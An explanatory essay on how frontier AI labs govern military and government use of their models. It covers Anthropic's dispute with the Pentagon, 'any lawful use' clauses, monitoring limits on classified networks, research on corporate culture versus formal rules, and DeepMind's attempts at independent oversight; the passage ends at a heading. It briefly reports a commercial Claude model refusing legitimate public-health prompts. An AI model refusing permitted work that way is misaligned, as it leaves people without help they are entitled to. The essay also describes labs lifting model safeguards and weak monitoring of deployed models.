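# Culture and formal rules in frontier AI labs' military and government work

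## How an AI lab comes to work for the military

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini (largely through its subsidiary DeepMind), and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. By the summer of 2025 all four had agreements with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. Much, but not all, of the work is office work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis and simulation among the military uses of Claude. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify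 targets.

A company that takes on military work has to decide who may approve it and what the customer may not do. Some companies leave this mainly to their leaders' judgement and shared values. Others write rules and set up review bodies, and most do some of both. How much either approach can control depends on how the deal works.

### From first partner to classified network

Anthropic's deal is the easiest to follow, because the company later sued the government and a judge set out the undisputed facts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, before Anthropic signed its 2025 agreement with the Pentagon's AI office. The agencies got Claude through other companies. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026)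 recounts that in late 2024 Anthropic partnered with Palantir, a data-analysis firm that sells to the military, to offer its models to these agencies on Amazon's cloud.

This route presumably appeals to young AI companies because an established contractor already has the contracts, cleared staff and approved computer systems they lack. The drawback is that the lab deals with the military indirectly. For example, Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers may and may not do with its models, reached the Pentagon through the platform partners that agreed to it.

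From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, again through partners. Meanwhile, Anthropic obtained the permissions it needed in its own name. The Pentagon's security agency gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 the government authorised Claude for the most sensitive grades of unclassified cloud work. In July, Anthropic made an agreement directly with the military.

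In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated again, this time over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform that went live in December with Google's Gemini. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) describes it as a service for tasks such as writing and research, approved for sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow the department, its contractors and its subcontractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions, those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that shuts a supplier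 out of covered national security systems.

In the last stage, Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test it, partly by comparing its answers with those of humans. The Pentagon approves the model for operations only after these tests, which Anthropic does not run or supervise.

What a model might be used for depends heavily on which network it runs on. A classified network is a government computer network for secret material, with no connection to ordinary commercial systems. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported in early 2026 that Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran on unclassified ones. One of Axios' sources thought the dispute over lawful use hardly mattered on unclassified networks, since people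 would mostly use the models to make slides. The dispute matters a great deal on classified networks, where intelligence analysts and operational planners work.

### The agreements of July 2025

The direct agreement that Anthropic signed in July 2025 was one of four. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had split $600 million evenly among Anthropic, Google and xAI, a month after announcing a similar $200 million award to OpenAI. Each company could receive at most $200 million. GovCon Wire's *CDAO Partners With Frontier AI Companies to Strengthen National Security Capabilities* reports that the money was for what the office called "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps rather than answering a single question.

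The Intercept sued the government and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, which show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four also agreed to advise the Pentagon by giving feedback on its AI strategy, joining its tabletop exercises (simulated crises that participants talk through) and forecasting the risks of coming models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected particularly to the forecasting because it leaves companies to report on the dangers of their own products.

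Later amendments also expanded the agreements by adding deliverables, whose descriptions the government blacked out. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out while negotiating one such amendment, for classified networks. OpenAI signed its own amendment for classified networks on 27 February 2026. A company that approves a prototype may therefore have to decide, within a year, about something quite different under the same contract.

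### Where a company can set a limit

A lab can limit military use of its models in roughly five places: published principles, the usage policy, the contract, the behaviour of the model, and monitoring. Outsiders know little about who decides at each. Shoker, who led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years, makes this complaint in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. The division of labour described here is partly inferred from the few documented cases.

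A company's chief executive and board usually set its published principles, including its red lines, the uses it says in advance it will not support. They can also withdraw them. OpenAI, for example, prohibited all military use when Shoker joined in 2021 and dropped the prohibition in 2024.

Policy staff typically draft the usage policy, and leaders decide what it will allow. Colleagues often asked Shoker for feedback on the military parts. Shoker found such policies vague and changeable, and thinks this suits leaders who want to keep their options open. The public version also may not be the one that applies. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military partners was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

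The contract matters more than the usage policy, because a usage policy constrains the customer only if the customer has agreed to it. A binding term is a provision that one party can enforce against the other. Lawyers and sales staff would ordinarily negotiate such terms, but Anthropic's chief executive did much of the negotiating personally. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the company can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. Ending the contract is a crude remedy, and the company can use it only if it finds out about the breach.

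The engineers who train a model control another limit on its use, because the model can refuse requests that the contract allows. In 2025 the standard commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Military customers ask for the same kind of adjustment on a larger scale. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military use. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* quotes contract papers that mention models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the phrase comes from a draft that OpenAI rejected, although a government lawyer had at first confirmed the document as final.

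*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes government contract templates from October 2026 that require suppliers to document that their models are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

Safety and security engineers do the monitoring. On a commercial service, they can run classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious requests, and can sometimes block a request in real time. They may not be able to do some or all of this on a classified network.

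### What a company can see on a classified network

Anthropic can see and control very little of what the military does with Claude Gov. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene. Once a model is in place, the company cannot alter it or shut it down. The model does not change by itself, and a new version has to replace the old one entirely. The district court therefore called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit". This evidence came from Anthropic, which had a reason to stress how little control it had, since the government was accusing it of having a back door. But the government offered nothing to rebut the evidence.

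Earlier accounts were less clear. One of Axios' sources doubted that Anthropic could see enough to be comfortable with every use of its model, while another said that the company could see how the model was used and was confident that customers followed its policies. Both may be right if that confidence rested on what partners told Anthropic rather than on anything it could observe. This is a guess, but it has some support. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and the executive had made the remark to a software contractor, not to the Pentagon. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

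People in the field sometimes offer "API access" as reassurance. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model on a server and receive answers. When the model runs on a lab's own servers, the lab can keep records, filter requests, change the model and cut off a customer. It can do these things because it runs the servers, not because the customer uses an API. Inside a classified network, the same interface can connect to a model on a government-approved cloud, where the records stay inside the network and only people with the right clearance may read them.

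OpenAI says it has kept more control than this. Under its agreement, the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safety software around it, and engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved. The company says this lets it verify that the Pentagon respects its red lines. Outsiders cannot check this claim, because the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the February contract. The documents released so far for Google and xAI have no such section, but their classified agreements, which may have one, have not been released.

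Even full access to the records would leave gaps. A request to summarise the movements of forty telephones reads much the same whether the owners are foreign soldiers or American protesters. Cloud hosting keeps a model off a drone that has lost its connection, but someone could still pass the model's output to a weapon or to the person aiming one. Both points are inferences from how the technology works, not reports of what has happened.

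The Pentagon has the opposite worry. Wei and Shu argue that a supplier can shape military decisions without holding any command. It can build refusals into a model, change the model's behaviour with a new version, threaten to withdraw, or keep the records that would explain a failure. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test these claims, and the case of Claude Gov weakens part of their argument, since Anthropic could not change a model already in place. The threat to withdraw is more realistic, because a military that wants the newest models depends on the companies that make them, and a company can refuse each new delivery.

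### The any lawful use clause

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, issued a memorandum setting out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. He also asked for new models to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release, and judged moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend.

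An "any lawful use" clause replaces the company's list of prohibited uses with the law, so the government can use the model for any legal purpose. Defense One (2026) read it as applying to AI the same legal standard that governs military force in general. Officials who defend the clause say that elected leaders and the military should decide how the model is used, and that commanders cannot argue individual cases with a supplier. Later in 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to put their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, conclude that the new deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how the technology is used.

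Civilian agencies have not gone as far. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, had drafted a licence "for any lawful Government purpose". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the agency pulled back from those terms in the June 2026 version.

Bulk data is the clearest example of how a lawful use can cross a company's red lines. A government agency can buy location records from phone apps, browsing histories from data brokers and financial records from other firms. The Internet Governance Project, an academic policy group, points out that these purchases are legal and that the volume of data used to limit what anyone could do with it. An AI model removes that limit because it can combine the records into a profile of each person's life, for millions of people, without breaking the law at any step.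 A company that rules out mass surveillance of Americans would consider this a violation, but an "any lawful use" clause permits it. A contract can explicitly prohibit such use, as when OpenAI and the Pentagon added a term in March 2026 against deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired data.

What counts as lawful is also open to interpretation. Shoker recalls two cases in which officials stretched or exploited legal rules: the Bush administration's torture memos and the Obama administration's exclusion of certain civilians from the count of drone-strike deaths. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government's own lawyers will normally be the first to judge whether a use is lawful, and on a classified network the supplier may never learn that a question arose.

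### Current policy on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without a human deciding on each engagement. US policy does not ban such weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, and rigorous testing under realistic conditions before deployment. Shoker thought Anthropic's demand on this point was close to existing policy. The dispute is easier to understand given that militaries have not agreed on what "appropriate" means. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

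The directive is also department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without an act of Congress. If a company's only limit is that use be "lawful", such a change would alter what the company allows. OpenAI says its contract avoids this by tying use to the laws and policies in force when it was signed.

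## The general case for culture and for procedure

Tying a contract to the laws in force on the day of signing protects a company against later changes in the law, but not against uses that neither side foresaw. AI changes fast enough that there will be many of these. Economists, lawyers and sociologists have studied this problem in ordinary organisations for decades. Some of their work supports relying on leaders' judgement and shared values (culture-based governance), and some supports written rules and review bodies (procedure-based governance). Very little of it concerns AI labs, so applying it to them takes some guesswork.

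### Principles for events nobody foresaw

The economist David Kreps made an influential argument for culture in a 1990 chapter, "Corporate Culture and Economic Theory". It starts from a game in which a customer decides whether to trust a firm, and the firm then honours or abuses that trust. Suppose the firm earns 10 by honouring it and 15 by abusing it, and that nobody trades with a firm that has cheated. If the game happens once, the firm cheats, and a customer who expects this stays away. If the game repeats every year, and the firm values next year's income at a fraction d of this year's, then honesty is worth 10 / (1 − d) in total, while cheating brings in 15 once. The firm therefore does better by being honest whenever d is above one third. This holds even if the customer is different each time, as long as each one learns how the firm treated the others.

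This works if everyone agrees on what counts as cheating. When something unforeseen happens, the firm has made no promise about it, so people have no obvious way to tell whether it kept its word. Kreps proposed that a firm adopt a principle broad enough to cover such events and let people judge it by that principle. For Kreps, corporate culture is partly the principle and partly the way the firm teaches it to staff and outsiders.

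*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) argues that colleagues can act on any behavior they see, even when no one could prove it in court. For example, an employee who treats customers badly is unlikely to end up in court, but the rest of the office can shun him. This works only if the norm is coarse enough that people easily notice violations, and if leaders follow it too. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has also argued for relying on trust.

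The argument depends on somebody seeing what the firm did. Few people outside the military can see what a lab does on a classified network, so it could drop its principle there and keep its reputation, at least until someone leaked the story.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have a related dispute about how precise a law should be. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a law against driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, defines the difference by timing. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court settles the content of a standard afterwards. Kaplow points out that a law's level of detail is a separate question.

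Rules therefore take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to use, because every driver has to guess what a court would call excessive, and every court has to decide that again. If writing the rule takes F more units of effort, and each use of the standard takes c more, the rule saves effort overall once the situation has come up more than F / c times. So rules suit common, similar situations, and standards suit rare, varied ones. People are also more likely to follow a rule than a standard, since they can easily find out what the rule requires.

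On this account, a lab should write rules for requests it gets every day and use standards for those that may come up only once. Real limits often mix the two. The Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force is clearly a standard. Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance of Americans looks more like a rule, though much still depends on what "mass" means.

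Two things limit how far this applies to labs. Courts apply legal standards, but a lab that adopts a standard for military use usually has no equivalent. Either the lab's own executives, who may want the contract, or the customer decides what the standard requires. The simple arithmetic also leaves out how bad one mistake could be. It may be worth writing a rule for something that happens only once if a mistake would kill people.

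### Why a limit should be hard to change

The case for procedure rests largely on the worry that leaders may mean what they say today and want something else next year. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed a version of this problem in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977), using a flood plain as one example. A government that doesn't want anyone to build there announces that it won't pay for flood defences. Once people have built houses, though, paying for the defences becomes the sensible choice. People foresee this and build, so the government ends up with houses it didn't want, even though each of its decisions was reasonable.

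A lab's red line could fail in much the same way. The lab says it will never support some use. Later a large customer asks for it, rival labs have already agreed, and the leaders conclude (perhaps sincerely) that staying involved is better than leaving the work to someone less careful. A customer who expects the lab to give in will keep asking.

A limit binds, then, only if changing it is costly or visible. Roughly, leaders will keep a limit as long as

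B < K + pL

where B is what they would gain by dropping it, K is the direct cost of changing it, p is the chance that people notice, and L is what the company would lose if they did, such as staff or reputation. For a sentence on a website K is close to zero, so everything depends on people noticing and caring. A contract term seems much firmer, but the lab and the Pentagon can amend their contract whenever both want to, and nobody else has a say. K is higher when a third party has to consent, for example a trustee whom the executives can't dismiss.

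Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that limiting one's own options can also help in a negotiation. A negotiator who has no power to concede is hard to push, provided the other side knows this and hasn't limited its own options in the same way.

One objection is that a bad limit becomes as hard to change as a good one. A complete ban on military work, like the one OpenAI dropped in 2024, presumably also rules out translating manuals and protecting hospital computers on army bases. As a compromise, a lab could let its leaders change a limit but require them to publish the change, with reasons, some months before it takes effect. This brings p close to one without raising K much.

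### What surveys of employees found

Much of the evidence for culture goes back to *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, a survey by Treviño, Weaver, Gibson and Toffler (1999). Most large American companies had set up ethics and compliance programmes by then, partly because federal sentencing guidelines from 1991 promised lighter penalties to firms that had one. According to *Regulating for ethical culture* (Treviño, Haidt and Filabi, 2017), the researchers surveyed more than 10,000 randomly selected employees at all levels of six large companies in different industries. Employees picked from a list the goals they thought their company's programme served. The researchers sorted these into four orientations: encouraging shared values, catching and punishing violations, keeping good relations with outsiders such as customers, and protecting top managers from blame.

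They then compared the answers with seven outcomes. One was how often employees had seen any of 32 kinds of misconduct in the past year, such as lying to customers or falsifying financial reports. Others included whether staff noticed ethical issues, asked for advice and felt able to bring bad news to a manager. Programmes that employees saw as values-based had the best results on all seven. Those aimed at compliance or at outsiders also helped, but less. Employees who thought the programme existed to shield top managers saw more misconduct and were less likely to seek advice.

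The survey also covered nine features of the company's wider culture, including fair treatment of staff and open discussion of ethical issues. Killingsworth, a compliance lawyer, reports in *Modeling the Message* (2012) that each of the nine improved all seven outcomes, and that together they mattered more than the type of programme. He also cites two large studies by the psychologist Tom Tyler and colleagues, which traced over 80 percent of employees' choices about following rules to their sense of right and wrong and their view of the employer's legitimacy, and less than 20 percent to fear of punishment or hope of reward.

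Rules are still useful. Weaver and Treviño's *Compliance and values oriented ethics programs* (1999), a study of one large financial company, linked a compliance orientation with four good outcomes and a values orientation with seven. Weaver (2014), in *Encouraging ethics in organizations*, concludes from later research that a code of conduct has little or no effect by itself but can do some good in a company whose climate is already ethical. Treviño and her co-authors likewise favour a mostly values-based mixture, with discipline for people who break the rules. Some evidence suggests that procedure also helps to build culture. A survey by the accounting firm KPMG, cited by Killingsworth, found that companies with a comprehensive compliance programme scored more than twice as high as others on employees' belief that whistleblowers would be safe from retaliation. But companies with a good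 culture may simply be more willing to pay for a full programme.

The 1999 survey is open to the same doubt. It shows correlations, and the same employees described both the programme and the outcomes, so people who liked their employer may have rated everything favourably. Applying the survey to military contracts raises a bigger problem. It studied what makes employees behave well under rules that their leaders set, but the hard question at a lab is what restrains the leaders. Treviño and colleagues warn that top managers are often the last to know that their company's culture has gone wrong.

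### Advertised values and integrity

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), in *The value of corporate culture*, come closer to the question of leaders, because they compared what companies claim with what employees think of senior management. In the 2013 version of the paper, they first read the websites of all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Some 85 percent had a section on corporate culture, and 70 percent advertised integrity. The researchers found no significant correlation between the advertised values and profitability, market value or the frequency of class action suits, but customer satisfaction was higher at firms that advertised integrity. In a 2011 draft, they also reported that advertised values did not correlate with the values that employees, or even managers, held.

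For the second part, they used surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. The data cover 679 companies and about 410,000 full-time employees between 2007 and 2011. They measured integrity using employees' ratings, from 1 to 5, of two statements: that management's actions match its words, and that management is honest and ethical in its business practices. A rise of one standard deviation in integrity was associated with a rise of 0.19 standard deviations in Tobin's q (a company's market value relative to the value of its assets) and 0.09 in profitability. Because cheerful employees might rate everything highly, the researchers controlled for answers to an unrelated statement, such as whether the workplace was physically safe, and the correlation remained.

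The effects are small to moderate, and the authors say they don't prove causation. The companies had also volunteered for a contest to be a good employer. The outcome is financial success rather than restraint, and a lab could have honest managers, happy staff and excellent profits while selling the military whatever it asks for.

Still, a published list of principles seems to be poor evidence of how a company will act. The study also offers little support for formal structure. Integrity was 0.21 standard deviations lower at publicly traded companies than at similar private ones, and the usual measures of good corporate governance, such as the share of outsiders on the board, made no detectable difference. But those arrangements exist mainly to protect shareholders, so the study barely tests the effect of a review body meant to protect anyone else.

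### How culture fails

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in a joint of a booster rocket. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that engineers had found damage to these seals as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. More damage followed, and each safe return made the next case look more normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying because of the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers reversed it.

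Vaughan's account is awkward for advocates of either culture or procedure. NASA had plenty of procedures, and she concluded that its managers had largely followed the rules. But their shared idea of an acceptable risk had shifted, and the formal reviews then applied that idea.

It happened again seventeen years later, when foam insulation broke off during the launch of the shuttle Columbia and struck its wing. The shuttle disintegrated on its way home in February 2003, killing another seven people. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and rule on every request to waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost, so that the people making the decision would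 lose nothing if a launch was delayed.

A similar drift could happen at an AI lab, even if everyone involved were sincere. The military might use a model for office work, then to summarise intelligence, then to rank possible targets, with each step looking much like the one before. This is only an analogy, and a lab gets less feedback than NASA, which could at least inspect the damaged seals it recovered.

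### How rules fail

John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the opposite failure in "Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony" (1977). They argued that organisations often adopt offices, policies and procedures because regulators, investors or the public expect them. These make the organisation look legitimate, whether or not they help with the work. Often they get in the way, so the organisation keeps them for show and does the work separately, which sociologists call decoupling. Inspection would reveal that the work doesn't follow the procedures, so people inside the organisation tend to avoid looking too closely and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

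*The Tyson Story* (Copeland, 2000) retells a good example, that of General Electric. In the 1950s the company had a written instruction to obey the antitrust laws and to consult its lawyers when in doubt. A second directive went further than the law required. Its chairman, Ralph Cordiner, spoke of antitrust compliance as a central part of his leadership. Meanwhile, General Electric and other makers of heavy electrical equipment were fixing prices and rigging bids. Twenty-nine companies and 45 individuals eventually pleaded guilty or no contest, seven people went to jail, and General Electric paid the largest fine, $437,500. The judge remarked that the company had broken its directive more than it had followed it.

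Nobody knows how common it is for a company's rules to exist for show. Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs* notes that academic studies of failed programmes are rare. Such a company has good reason to keep researchers from studying its rules.

### Measuring safety culture at AI companies

Recent assessments of AI companies' culture mostly measure documents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades companies in six areas. It draws partly on a questionnaire sent to the companies, in which 16 of 34 questions concern whistleblowing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the overall grades: C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a fail for xAI. The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments,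 as one would expect of promises that are easy to change. Fortune (2025) reports that, for the previous edition, a panel of academics and governance experts read public material and the answers from the five of eight companies that had returned the questionnaire.

That edition came closer to assessing culture in two places. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored the companies' policies item by item, and all eight got zero for staff training and for outside certification of the reporting system. For the institute's indicator on reporting culture, assessors looked at known resignations, disputes and cases of retaliation. At OpenAI, they recorded safety-related resignations and a dispute over agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company, but no new public incidents since the summer of 2025. The lack of new incidents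 is hard to interpret, because staff may have nothing to report or may be afraid to report it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) shows the weakness of scoring documents. It gives xAI 75 percent for a "strong speak-up culture" because the company promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation in its safety framework, and 50 percent for risk culture because the framework mentions surveying employees. The policies may be good, but the scores reflect what xAI advertises, and Guiso and colleagues learned almost nothing about how other companies performed from that kind of evidence.

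Asking the staff would be better, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is trying to do that. With Coventry University, it has designed an anonymous survey for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey asks what concerns staff might raise, what stops them and how their company handles concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare companies. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes the group's earlier research, which found that most lab insiders did not know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy. About half doubted that they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious concern. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are not a random sample of staff, but a reporting procedure that most employees have never heard of is still a fairly clear example of what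 Meyer and Rowan described.

Who receives the reports matters as well. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Some staff go outside the company instead. Of the 30 selected anonymous disclosures that AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* tracked between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 concerned AI safety.

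### Four questions for any arrangement

The research doesn't favour one approach strongly enough to settle the matter in general. It does suggest what to ask about a particular arrangement.

1. Who decides? It matters whether the person or body with the final say also gains from the contract.
2. Did the company fix the limit in advance? Leaders who choose a limit after the customer has asked are choosing under pressure.
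3. Who can check? Both a reputation and a rule depend on someone outside the decision being able to see what happened.
4. What does it cost to change the limit? The cost may be money, a public explanation, or the consent of someone who is free to refuse.

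## DeepMind's attempt at independent oversight, 2014 to 2021

DeepMind's founders worried about who would control their technology long before any military wanted it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010, hoping to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, its best-known work was a program that had taught itself to play Atari video games. The founders spent the next seven years trying, without success, to keep some formal control over what they built. By the end, Hassabis had largely stopped believing in the kind of structure they had asked for.

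Much of what outsiders know about this attempt comes from *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. The book is therefore a good guide to what Hassabis wanted and how he now explains it, but Google's side of the negotiations is less clear.

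### What Google agreed to in 2014

DeepMind's founders sold the company on the condition that, in Hassabis's words, "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would go to "military or intelligence purposes". His description is quoted in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026 and resigned over Google's agreement with the Pentagon, so he is not a neutral source, but here he quotes Hassabis directly.

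As Hassabis described it, the condition was much broader than the red lines that AI companies argued about in 2026. It had no exception for defensive work or office tasks, so an army couldn't have used a DeepMind model even to translate a manual.

How firmly it bound Google is unclear because the sale agreement isn't public. In principle, the sellers of a company can sue if the buyer breaks a term of the sale. But the sellers best placed to notice a breach were the founders, who now worked for Google, and it is hard to say what financial loss they could have claimed. After a few years, most of the people with a right to complain might also have sold any remaining stake or moved on.

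A second document, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, placed control of any AGI that DeepMind created with an ethics board, according to Hal Hodson's 2019 article "DeepMind and Google" in *1843* magazine. This form of procedure-based governance is weaker than it sounds, because such a board has little to do until somebody builds AGI, and people disagree about what would count as AGI. A military customer could find many uses for systems that fall well short of it.

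### The meeting at SpaceX

In August 2015 Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, hosted a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, his rocket company. Cade Metz and colleagues reported in the New York Times in 2023 that the meeting was a failure and that the board never met again. In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI, which they founded partly to keep Google from controlling the most powerful AI.

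Within four months, one of the people DeepMind had turned to for oversight had helped set up its main rival. This was partly bad luck, but it would have been hard to avoid. A review body needs members who understand the work and gain nothing from the outcome. In 2015 few people took AGI seriously, and many of those who did had investments or plans of their own.

### Project Mario

Mallaby reports that the founders next sought to make DeepMind a "global interest company", in talks called Project Mario. No such form exists in company law, but the term roughly meant a company with duties to the world at large as well as to its owner. The nine-member board would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent company since 2015) and three independents.

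If each company's three members vote together, the independents settle every dispute, and DeepMind needs two of their three votes to win. If each independent decides separately and is equally likely to support either side, DeepMind wins half the time. If Alphabet or a government pressures the independents until each has only a 30 percent chance of supporting DeepMind, all three support it about 3 percent of the time (0.3³) and exactly two do about 19 percent of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7), so its chances of winning fall to 22 percent. Fairly mild pressure on three people would have more than halved DeepMind's chances, and whoever appointed those three would have held much of the power.

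Even so, the proposal would have prevented Google from deciding alone what to do with DeepMind's technology. At least three people outside both companies would presumably have known what Google wanted to do with it. An independent member who lost a vote could have resigned and said why.

The founders also prepared in case Google refused. They planned a $5 billion fund to finance leaving the company, and Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion of it. Being able to leave could have helped them negotiate better terms, even if they never spent the money.

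The threat may not have been very credible. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of about £470 million for 2018, or some $630 million at the time. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted about eight years. But most of DeepMind's income came from Google, and a breakaway company would have lost it. The cost of training AI models was also about to rise steeply. The founders could have taken colleagues with them but not the code or the computers, which belonged to Google. Metz and colleagues report that when the founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed.

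By 2018 the talks had reached a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the contract. Those points are usually not binding, but the term sheet was the closest the founders came to a binding agreement on who would control their work.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, resisted, probably for reasons of strategy and control. In 2016 he had announced that the world was moving from "mobile first" to "AI first", and he was rebuilding Google's products around AI. Under the proposal, Alphabet would have kept paying for one of the world's best AI laboratories while holding three of the nine votes on what happened to its work. Few chief executives would agree to that, whatever they thought about safety, and shareholders might reasonably have questioned why Google had bought the company.

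Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had led the purchase of DeepMind and was the person its founders had trusted when they sold. Page gave up running Alphabet in December 2019, and Pichai, who had inherited the understanding with DeepMind but had not made it, took over that job too.

### The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons

During these talks, DeepMind made a public promise that didn't need Google's consent. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. Its signatories agreed that a machine should never decide to kill a person, and promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its three founders signed as individuals. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) also lists Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, and other senior people at Google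 as signatories.

The pledge was narrower than the 2014 condition because it covered only one kind of weapon, leaving out surveillance, intelligence and all other military uses. It was also easier for outsiders to check, at least in part, because anyone could read it and see who had signed. But it had no review body and no procedure for deciding whether someone had broken it.

This became a practical problem in 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Turner rejects the possible defense that selling a general model to an army isn't the same as supporting autonomous weapons. In his view, Google gave up its power to restrict the model's uses while the customer openly wanted such weapons, and not knowing what the customer does with the model is no excuse. He thinks anyone who signed the pledge should explain how staying at Google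 is consistent with it, renounce it openly, or leave.

The pledge's wording alone doesn't settle the argument, because "support" could mean anything from designing a weapon's targeting system to working for a company that sells software to its maker. A body with the power to interpret the pledge could have given an answer, but there was none, so each signatory decided privately what they had promised.

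Dean left Google in August 2026. Turner welcomed his departure as keeping the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon deal.

### How DeepMind lost its separate control

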